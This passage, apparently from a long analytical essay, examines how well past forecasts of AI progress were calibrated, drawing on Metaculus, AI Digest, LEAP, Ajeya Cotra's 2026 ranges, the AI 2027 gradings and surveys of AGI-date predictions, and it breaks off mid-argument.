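A real connection could still exist, because a score based on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls a measured correlation towards zero. Most of the questions were also not about AI. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, which will allow a test over seven or eight years instead of two or three.

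### Why Metaculus's yes-or-no questions could not settle calibration

Metaculus has the largest record of AI forecasts from this period. Its forecasts on 64 yes-or-no questions had a Brier score of 0.207. In 2023, a critic calculated a score of 0.237 and called it close to the 0.25 that forecasting 50% on every question would get. Metaculus replied that the critic had used only some of its AI questions, and that the score on the full set was clearly better than chance.

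Both scores are compatible with good calibration, since the questions may have been hard. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can average below 0.207 only if many of the events have probabilities below about 29% or above about 71%.

Sixty-four questions are also too few to detect moderate overconfidence. Suppose a forecaster says 80% for events that happen 70% of the time. His expected Brier score is 0.22, compared with 0.21 for someone who says 70%. Over 64 questions, luck typically moves the average score by about 0.03, three times the difference between the two expected scores.

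Comparing stated probabilities directly with outcomes is a better test, but it requires grouping the questions by probability, and ten bands leave only about six questions in each. If events in the 80% band really happened 70% of the time, the expected number of events in a band of six would be 4.2 instead of 4.8. Metaculus drew 50% intervals around the observed frequencies in its own bands, and about half of them included the line of perfect calibration. A calibrated forecaster would expect this result, but a moderately overconfident one could easily get it too.

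Metaculus also scored 88 questions with numerical answers. Its community had an average CRPS of 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spread its probability evenly across each question's range. Luck is very unlikely to explain that gap. But the evenly spread forecast is easy to beat if the range is wide, and the CRPS combines errors in a forecast's centre and width. The Metaculus researcher who ran the analysis acknowledged that the community had been overconfident on the AI questions where it did worst.

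### Surprises in both directions

In 2021, the forecaster Charles Dillon examined the centre and width of the forecasts on Metaculus's AI questions separately. He used the community's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, because later forecasts are often made when the answer is nearly obvious.

Sixteen of the numerical questions had resolved and had clear implications for the speed or safety of AI progress. On eight of them, progress was faster or less safe than Metaculus had predicted, and on the other eight it was slower or safer, so there was no sign of bias. But only two of the 16 outcomes fell in the middle half of the forecast distribution, when about eight should have. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would do that badly only 0.2% of the time.

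This is the clearest evidence from the period that ranges were too narrow. The two results that fell inside their ranges were both counts of papers published on a topic, which usually follow a steady trend. Some of the others depended on events outside AI, such as a rise in the price of graphics chips when people bought them to mine bitcoin. However, Dillon had only 16 questions, and he decided by hand which answers counted as faster progress.

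He found a different fault in the forecasts on 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some development would happen by a certain date. They implied that about 17 would happen, but only 11 did. A calibrated forecaster would see a shortfall that large about 2.5% of the time, again assuming independence. The shortfall barely affected the Brier score, which was 0.2027 when a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect 0.2032, because the extra "no" answers improved the score on unlikely events and worsened it on likely ones.

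Forecasts of dates were harder to interpret because questions whose events were running late hadn't resolved yet. Seven of the 41 questions had resolved, six of them earlier than the community's median, but this doesn't show that AI was moving faster than expected. Dillon therefore counted the unresolved questions too. The community had given five of the 41 events at least a 75% chance of happening by the time of the analysis, and only two of them had happened.

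The most careful later update is by Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making organisation that had commissioned a set of AI questions from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved. Progress on benchmarks was faster than forecast, while computing power and the number of papers grew more slowly than forecast. Economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, were also slightly below the forecasts, but chance could explain the difference.

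When the analyst pooled all the questions, the errors largely cancelled and no overall bias remained. A formal version of the flat-histogram check also found no clear miscalibration.

This test is not very sensitive to narrow ranges, though. With 69 questions and the usual 5% threshold, about a quarter of the outcomes could fall below the forecasts' 10th percentiles without the test detecting a problem. Another result suggests that there was a problem in this lower tail. When a forecast was too optimistic, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts were calibrated, four times as many outcomes should fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th.

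About 30% of the forecasts also scored worse than an even spread over the question's whole range. This happens only when a forecast gives the region around the answer less probability than an even spread would. The average log score was well below Metaculus's average for all numerical questions, even though this tournament offered prize money. Open Philanthropy notes that the questions may just have been harder.

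Some of the questions measured AI progress poorly. For example, one set was about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly ran scientific simulations at the time. A slow year for those computers is weak evidence about AI progress, so the overestimates on hardware don't offset the underestimates on benchmarks. The overestimates do show that the forecasters could err in either direction.

One result points towards forecasts that were too cautious. In a smaller set of Metaculus questions from 2019 and 2020, a group of forecasters that included AI safety experts gave probabilities for 23 yes-or-no questions that later resolved. Their probabilities seemed slightly too close to 50%, but the evidence was very weak and also consistent with good calibration.

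### Intervals that cannot all be right

The studies described so far could be scored only once the answers were known. In *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini looked for overconfidence without waiting for the answers. Late in 2024, he had asked readers of his website for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030.

One question was what share of the other participants the best available AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. The answer has to be between 0% and 100%, and readers could have given that whole range. Many instead gave narrow ranges that differed so much that at most half of those ranges can contain the answer.

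If one person gives a 90% interval of 20% to 50% and another gives 60% to 95%, at most one of the intervals can contain the answer. Their chances of being right can therefore add up to no more than 100%, but each person claims 90%, which makes 180%. At least one of them is too confident, though nobody knows yet which.

The same argument works for a crowd. Let c(x) be the share of people whose intervals contain the value x. When the answer arrives, the share who were right will be c(answer), and this can't exceed the highest value that c(x) reaches anywhere:

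coverage ≤ maximum of c(x)

If that maximum is 50%, average coverage on the question is at most 50%, even though everyone claimed 90%. Coverage will be lower if the answer falls where fewer intervals overlap.

Poor coverage on a single question doesn't prove that a group is badly calibrated overall. With 30 questions, people could reach 50% coverage on one and still average 90% if they averaged a little over 91% on the others. But if coverage were at most 50% on seven or more questions, they couldn't average 90% even with perfect coverage on the rest. Carlini reports that the overconfidence was consistent across all the questions.

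The method tests only the width of the intervals, and only for the group as a whole. A crowd that fails is overconfident, but a few readers may have been well calibrated, and the overlap can't identify them. The method can also miss overconfidence completely. If everyone gives the same narrow interval, c(x) reaches 100% and the crowd passes, even if the interval is in the wrong place.

Some of the scatter could come from readers disagreeing about which contests were well known, or what counted as an AI system that anyone could buy. The readers were volunteers from one website, and some may not have thought hard about what a 90% interval means. These are good reasons not to apply the 50% figure to professional forecasters, although that figure is close to what psychologists find with trivia questions.

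Carlini saw overconfidence both in readers who expected AGI to put everyone out of work and in those who thought language models would never be useful. By the time he published the results, OpenAI had announced scores for its o3 model that he thought would probably beat more than 90% of contestants, so readers whose upper limit was below that were probably already wrong.

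## Forecasts made for 2025 and 2026

Carlini's readers were forecasting two to five years ahead, so most of their questions are still open. In December 2024 AI Digest, an online publication, began collecting forecasts for the end of 2025, and nearly all of those questions have closed. Its 421 respondents came mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, compared their forecasts with the results:

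| | Value at the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Share of 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 matches human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
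| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

### Benchmark scores

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on OSWorld and Cybench. The errors went in both directions, unlike those of Hypermind's forecasters, who were too low on every language benchmark they missed in 2022 and 2023.

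The FrontierMath median was accurate partly because two errors cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median among people who answered before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median among those who answered afterwards was about 10% above it. The 24% was OpenAI's own measurement. In Epoch AI's tests, which determined the correct answer to the survey question, o3 scored 18.7%.

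The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* also missed on SWE-bench Verified, predicting a score of 85% by the middle of 2025. The project's own review, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that the best score had been 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), reports 80% for the same model in August and 82% for a newer one at the end of September, and calls the forecast remarkably close.

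The two checks probably counted different test set-ups. Their results for a single model differ by 5.5 points, nearly as much as the 7-point error in AI Digest's median forecast. Being a month late also matters more than it seems, because the scenario came out in April and a month is about a fifth of the time from then to the end of August.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The second group did slightly better, though chance could easily explain the difference. As in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, short-range accuracy didn't show whose long-range view was right.

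### Revenue, public concern and risk

The largest error was on revenue. The three companies were bringing in nearly twice as much as the median respondent expected, even though the respondents were unusually optimistic as a group.

About half of the error came from a starting figure that was too low. AI Digest had told respondents that the companies' annualized revenue was $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that figure dated from August 2024. By December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, as revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year.

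Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, came third in the survey and still put revenue at only about $17 billion. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. She noted that this reverses the usual view that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI will be. *AI 2027* did better on revenue. It predicted $18 billion for OpenAI alone, and the company reached about $20 billion. But that forecast was made in April 2025, with several more months of data.

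By contrast, respondents overestimated public concern. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. Cotra's forecast was also somewhat too high. When the *AI 2027* team graded their scenario again in August 2026, public concern was their biggest error. They wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier.

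These forecasters overestimated results on one coding benchmark and public attention to AI, but underestimated sales, so they were not consistently too excited or too cautious. The forecasts are not independent evidence of this pattern, because Cotra was one of AI Digest's respondents and the others were following much the same news.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own official ratings of the risks from its models:

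| Risk | Rise in question | Median probability | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

The three probabilities that can be scored have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's calibration, and the outcomes depended on OpenAI's decisions as well as on its models. Many respondents did not think AI could give a novice much help in making a weapon. Some also expected OpenAI to avoid reporting higher risks.

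### How many intervals contained the result

An accurate median doesn't show whether anyone's range was wide enough. AI Digest let respondents add 80% intervals, and 111 to 149 respondents gave usable intervals on each question.

Overall, these intervals contained the result 77% of the time, close to the 80% expected of a calibrated group. Coverage was 81% on the five benchmarks and 65% on the other two questions. This is far better than people did in the trivia studies, or than Carlini's readers can do on his programming contest question.

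The comparison with Carlini's readers is not quite fair, because AI Digest's respondents forecast only a year ahead and the survey form showed them the current value of each quantity. Giving an interval was also optional, and those who gave one may have been the more careful respondents.

The 906 intervals are also much weaker evidence than 906 independent tests would be, because they were scored against only seven results. If revenue had reached $18 billion instead of $30.4 billion, most of the revenue intervals that missed would probably have contained it, even though the forecasters would have been no more skilled.

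Coverage on a single question also cannot show whether intervals missed because they were centred on the wrong value or because they were too narrow. On revenue, 42% of the intervals missed when 20% should have, and the low median could explain much of that. On FrontierMath, the group's median was within a point of the result, yet almost a quarter of the intervals missed it. Individual forecasts fell on both sides of the result, some with ranges too narrow to reach it, and the median alone does not show those errors.

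Epoch AI gives coverage only by question, so some respondents may have been badly overconfident while others gave ranges that were too wide. Counting how many of the seven results each person's intervals contained would help show whether this happened.

### The expert panel

AI Digest surveyed volunteers, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute chose the participants for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel began in 2025 and will run for three years, according to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Every month the institute surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public. Sarma and colleagues point out that surveying the same people repeatedly should help show who changes their mind for good reasons. A new sample might give different answers just because it contains different people.

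LEAP's first clear miss was on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the best score on the hard problems. The median expert expected 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

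The miss was smaller than it looks in percentages. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, and that GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four leading models at the time of the survey had each solved one, and between them they had solved three. GPT-5.2 therefore raised the number of problems that some AI could solve from three to five. A system with an independent 14% chance on each problem would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time, and the question counts the best of many systems. The problems also change every quarter, so later scores could be lower. But the question will still resolve at 33% or higher, so the 2026 forecast has already failed.

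Within weeks, an AI system came close to the panel's end-of-2026 forecast for METR's time horizon. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, LEAP asked for the longest task that any AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, METR added a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, at 3 hours 6 minutes. This was above the public's median and only 18 minutes below the experts', with almost eight months left in the year (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

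A simple trend line would have given a higher forecast. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December requires a doubling time of about 216 days, longer than any of the three METR had published in January. The longest of those, 196.5 days, gives 3.7 hours, and the 131-day doubling time gives 5.8. The experts may have expected progress to slow, or they may not have worked out what the trend implied.

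Only the median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro has proved wrong so far. The time-horizon median was still slightly ahead of the best result in May. Neither case is much evidence about whether the experts' ranges were too narrow. The institute does collect ranges, which it can score once the year's questions close. For example, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the value of leading AI companies per employee in 2026 would be $13 million or less, and a 25% chance that it would be $21 million or more.

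### Cotra's ranges for 2026

Few individuals publish ranges as well as central estimates. In January 2026, Cotra posted forecasts for the end of the year on her blog and the Effective Altruism Forum, most with 20th and 80th percentiles. The range between these is a 60% interval, so a calibrated forecaster would expect two in five results to fall outside it.

| | Level in January | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile | Recent figure |
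|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 15 hours | 24 hours | About 40 hours | At least 16 hours (May) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | Not given | 169 | Not given | 167 (September) |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $60 billion | $110 billion | $300 billion | Over $105 billion without xAI (August) |

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. The leading score had been rising by 15.5 points a year, and Cotra expected it to gain 15. It stood at 161 in August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reached 167 in September, so her median forecast looks about right or slightly low.

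Her revenue median was probably too low again. Reuters reported that Anthropic's annual revenue run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). In August, The Business Times reported that OpenAI's was above $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, 2026). Together, the two companies had nearly reached her median four months early. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026), which relies on unnamed sources, would bring their combined total to about $135 billion.

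All these figures are still well inside her range. The year before, her revenue forecast was off by a factor of 1.8. An error of up to that size in either direction from $110 billion would put revenue between about $61 billion and $198 billion. Her range covers all of that, so her forecast can still be good even if she repeats the error.

The time-horizon forecast is harder to score. By early March, Cotra already thought it was clearly too conservative. But METR's test suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. She had said that her 80th percentile represented a horizon too long for METR to measure precisely, with 40 hours as a guess at the true value. METR's three June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are inconclusive because the one that counts cheating as failure is below her range and the other two are above it.

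She also described ten tasks, five that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026 and five harder ones at about 20%. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she checked them in mid-August with help from two AI models:

| | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
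| Organizing events | Arrange a child's birthday party: unclear | Arrange a wedding for 100 guests: not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard: not done |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: ambiguous |

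Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but her probabilities look well calibrated so far. She expected AI to complete four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. By August it had completed two or three of the easier tasks and arguably one of the harder ones. Several of these verdicts are judgment calls, and the two models she consulted gave different answers on some of them. Her impression that progress was fast comes largely from mathematics, where AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions in a few months. In January, people had told her that the list was probably too optimistic.

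She warned against applying the speed-up mechanically to larger milestones, because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and those tend to be easier for AI. Her bolder forecasts included a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, a probability that a single outcome can't prove right or wrong.

### The pace of *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo and his coauthors grade *AI 2027* by comparing the speed of events with the speed in their story. If the scenario reaches some level four months after publication and the world takes six, the pace is 4/6, or about 67%. A pace of 100% means events are on schedule. In early 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. By August they thought it was between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%.

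The result depends on how they combine the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66% of the predicted pace. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which are higher because seven of the predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The authors preferred the category figures because computing power matters less than what AI can do with it. That is reasonable, but the choice can shift the forecast by 11 months. The scenario has coding fully automated around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 84% of the predicted pace this would happen in May 2027, and at 58% in April 2028.

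They also changed the list between the two gradings. In August they dropped the predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025, which had gone badly, and those about computing power in late 2025. Some of the apparent rise in pace may come from this change. For time horizons, the measured pace also depends on the choice of baseline. Progress was at 104% of the pace of a typical run of their original model, but 66% of the pace of their published curve, which contained an error.

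A critic on the blog Second Thoughts argued that the most important prediction was how much AI would speed up AI research, and that progress there was only 17% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland replied that the number was low mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. For example, if the scenario put the speed-up at 20% at the start and 40% a year later, but they later decided the true figures were 5% and 23%, the speed-up would have grown by 18 points, close to the 20 expected. But measured from the original 20%, it would have grown by only 3 points, or 15% of the predicted pace.

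The reply is right about the arithmetic, and the critic added corrections to the post. But starting from too high a figure is still a forecasting error and still delays the date. Nobody can observe the speed-up directly, so the authors are comparing one of their estimates with another.

People who grade their own forecasts can easily be too lenient without meaning to. These authors published their predictions and results in a spreadsheet, kept the embarrassing 17% figure, and graded their SWE-bench forecast more harshly than an outsider did. But they still chose the measures, the weights and which predictions to retire.

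Kokotajlo then used the grade as evidence for his next forecast. Three extrapolations, from time horizons, revenue and the help AI gives programmers, had produced nearly the same date for fully automated coding. The 75% pace gave a similar date, and he made his forecast slightly more confident. But such agreement is a weak reason to narrow a range, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, which also share one underlying model. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they had tried not to look at the results first.

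A single figure for pace also hides how much progress differs between measures. The scenario puts the leading company's annualized revenue at $55 billion at the end of 2026, a level Anthropic had already passed by July if Reuters's source is right. A typical run of the original model puts the 80% time horizon at about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by then. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes in May, so reaching 120 hours would take more than five doublings, one every six or seven weeks. The model's curve bends sharply upwards, so a horizon that was on schedule in early 2026 could be far behind by December.

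None of this tests whether the authors' ranges were wide enough, because a scenario describes only one path. One of them said in a reply to *My AI Predictions for 2027* that the scenario had been roughly his 80th percentile for speed. He therefore thought a pace somewhat below 100% of the scenario's was the most likely outcome, so such a pace doesn't show that he was wrong. It would count against someone who had treated the scenario as a median, but we can't tell how much without a stated range.

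The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has a longer record but also gives no probabilities in its tally. It has graded 69 of its own predictions for the year ahead, made between 2018 and 2025, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Without probabilities, readers can't tell from the 48% hit rate whether the predictions were overconfident. That rate would be very good calibration if each prediction had been given a 50% chance, but very poor if each had been given 90%.

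## Forecasts of AGI dates that cannot yet be scored

Until people agree that AGI exists, researchers can test forecasts of its date only indirectly. They can check whether answers change with the wording of the question, whether forecasters revise their dates in a predictable direction, and whether experts' dates differ by more than their own uncertainty ranges would suggest.

### Why the date is hard to score

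AGI can arrive only once, so if it arrived in 2034, that one result couldn't show whether a forecaster whose median was 2034 had been skilful or lucky.

People may also disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that beats people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which domains make up the other 20%. One definition they describe replaces the threshold with a score, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 gets 27% and GPT-5 gets 57%. That makes progress easier to follow, but someone still has to decide which abilities to include.

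Skill on one-year questions may not carry over to AGI. Sarma and colleagues find no evidence on how much weight to give AI researchers, who know the field, and superforecasters, who know how to forecast. Experts tend to do well when a task repeats and they quickly learn whether they were right, according to research reviewed in *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). Forecasting an AGI date offers neither advantage. Armstrong and Sotala add that people are fairly good at estimating how long known work will take but poor at predicting when someone will have a new idea. Next year's benchmark scores depend mostly on known work, while AGI might need a new idea.

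Forecasts can also affect when AGI arrives. A prediction that AGI is near may attract money and talent that bring it nearer, and a prediction that it is far off may have the opposite effect.

### Ninety-five old predictions

Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 AI predictions dating back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint if a prediction gave a range, the 50% year if it gave one, and the median expert's date if it reported a group of experts. When someone predicted only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged.

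Gaps of 50 years between predicted dates were common. The most common range was 16 to 25 years after the prediction, with 34 of the 95 predictions. The study found no sign that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, a popular theory at the time. The researchers could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those dates fell within five years of the predictor's estimated death.

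The best-known claim in Armstrong and Sotala's paper is that experts' predictions look the same as everyone else's. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that this result came from a spreadsheet error, and both researchers agree. The column they had read as "expert" recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of, for example, a model. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was therefore an expert in some rows and a non-expert in others. Sarma and colleagues still quote the claim without the correction.

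Armstrong then compared the groups again, using a classification by occupation:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups no longer look alike, although he warned that the data were very sparse. Those who worked on AGI expected it soonest, perhaps because optimists are more likely to choose that work. *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, from AI Impacts, the research project where Grace works, adds that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. AI Impacts can identify no other substantial biases and thinks the predictions may still be fairly informative.

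The paper also found that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest. But a prediction can only have failed if its date has passed, so the 15 include no recent predictions with distant dates. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that newer predictions share the old ones' faults.

It can be reasonable to keep saying that AI is 20 years away. If AI had the same chance of arriving each year and the median wait was 20 years, "in 20 years" would be the right answer every year until it arrived. A forecaster who believed this would have put the chance of still waiting after 60 years at one in eight.

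The study provides little evidence about whether any one person's range was too narrow, because Armstrong's method reduced each range to a single date. It treated a forecast of "between 2020 and 2060" the same as a forecast of 2040 made with certainty. But the paper's advice to be much less certain about AI dates holds despite the error, since it is based mainly on how widely the dates were scattered.

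### Different answers to similar questions

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times and asks about full automation in two ways. Some questions ask when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others ask when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Sarma and colleagues report these medians:

| | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
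|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap | 104 years | 69 years |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The date forecast for every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, yet in 2023 it was 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues say that automating occupations also requires economic deployment, which would explain some of the gap. But the survey's instructions for both questions were to consider feasibility, not adoption.

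The surveys also vary the form of the question. Some researchers name the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, while others give the probability that it will happen by a set year. Both answers describe the same forecast, so someone who answers "2047" to the first question should answer "50%" when asked about 2047. In practice, answers tend to imply later dates when the survey fixes the year. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts the date by 10 to 15 years when the definition stays the same, about as much as the headline date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

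These gaps show that at least one set of answers is wrong, but not which one, so a forecaster has another layer of uncertainty to include. If his range has a standard deviation of 20 years and either of two wordings, 15 years apart, might reflect his real view, the standard deviation should be about 21. For wordings 69 years apart, it should be about 40. The form of the question therefore matters little to someone who already gives a wide range, but the difference between tasks and occupations could double his standard deviation.

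### The panel's "rapid progress" question

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, had a different wording problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario close to what some leaders of AI companies predict. But the survey had asked experts to predict what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events.

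titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. He expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share he expects is

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36

so he should answer 36%. This is the best answer under squared error, which the institute uses. Under absolute error the best answer would be 20%, because that is the more likely of his two outcomes.

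By the same calculation, an expert who held these views of the panel and answered 23% to the question as written would himself give rapid progress only about a 4% chance. Some panelists probably answered the simpler question instead, and one superforecaster said he had. The 23% could therefore reflect quite different beliefs, and nobody can now tell which.

Yarrow Bouchard, a reader, noticed the problem first, and the institute corrected the report after titotal took it up. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". The institute defended asking about the panel's future vote because that question can be scored, unlike one about progress itself. It also said the error had no large effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that one flawed question out of 18 didn't invalidate the rest. He suggested asking experts for both their own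 probability and their forecast of the panel's vote, which would keep the scoring and remove the ambiguity.

Bouchard also thought the slowest of the three scenarios was too fast. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. Anyone who expected slower progress had no scenario to choose, and this one may have made fast progress seem normal.

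### What revisions can show

A coherent forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way his probabilities will move. If he expects to raise a probability next year, he should raise it now.

For AGI, this rule has a catch. Let p be the probability that AGI arrives by some fixed year, and a the probability that it arrives within the next 12 months. If it arrives, p becomes 1. If it doesn't, and nothing else is learned, p falls to

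(p − a) / (1 − a)

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by a fixed year, including a 10% chance of arriving by some earlier date. If the earlier date passes without AGI, his probability for the fixed year falls to 33%. If AGI has arrived by then, that probability rises to 100%. Averaged over both cases, he still expects 40%. But as long as AGI hasn't arrived, we only see the first case, so his probability for a fixed year will tend to fall and his median will tend to move later, even if he is unbiased.

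In August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus for the arrival of "weakly general AI" was April 2027, 20 months away. By July 2026, about 11 months later, the median had slipped by 16 months to August 2028. To qualify, a single system must be able to pass a type of Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and a language test, and master an old video game.

The passing of time could explain very little of that delay or all of it, depending on how wide the original forecast was:

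| Forecast of the wait in August 2025 | 80% interval | Median after 11 months without arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation of 8 months | 10 to 30 months | May 2027 |
| Lognormal, relatively as wide as the one fitted to Ord's forecast | 5 to 80 months | February 2028 |
| Same chance every month | 3 to 66 months | March 2028 |
| Wider lognormal | 3.5 to 116 months | August 2028 |

A forecaster who held the narrow normal forecast and then moved his median to August 2028 would have raised his probability of arrival after that date from 2% to 50%. A coherent forecaster who gives an event probability p should think there is at most a 2p chance that his probability will ever rise to 50%, because he expects the event to happen in at least half of the cases where his probability rises that far. Here the limit is about 5%. One such jump could be bad luck, but a forecaster who makes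 them often is overconfident.

The Metaculus median alone can't show whether this happened. The group of forecasters may have changed, and they certainly learned other things besides the fact that the event hadn't occurred. The date can also move later because nobody has run the required tests.

The passing of time can't explain why a median moves earlier. Metaculus's median for AGI went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. If the 2020 forecast was proportionally as wide as Ord's, it gave about an 11% chance of arrival by 2033. The chance that this probability would ever rise to 50% was then at most 21%, so the revision was surprising but not absurd. If the 2020 forecast gave only a 2% chance, the limit would be 4%, and overconfidence would be a much better explanation.

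The AI Impacts revisions are less striking. The median for machines doing every task went from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in a later one. Assuming the same relative width, the 2022 forecast would have given about a 35% chance of arrival by 2047, and the 2023 forecast about a 41% chance by 2042. Raising either figure to 50% is an ordinary update. Two moves in the same direction are also only weak evidence that researchers are slow to update, especially as each survey had different respondents.

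LEAP avoids that last problem by surveying the same people more than once. In 2025 and again nine months later, it asked them to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts who answered both times raised their average from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. Ratings rose by more than a point for 15% of participants and fell by more than a point for 11%. A single rise of this size in the averages is compatible with coherent updating. But if the averages keep rising wave after wave, the panelists could have predicted the rise and should have raised their ratings sooner.

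### Disagreement as a test of width

Carlini's readers gave intervals that couldn't all be right. A similar argument works for experts who state a centre and a spread. For any group and any outcome,

average squared error of the members = squared error of their average + variance of their forecasts

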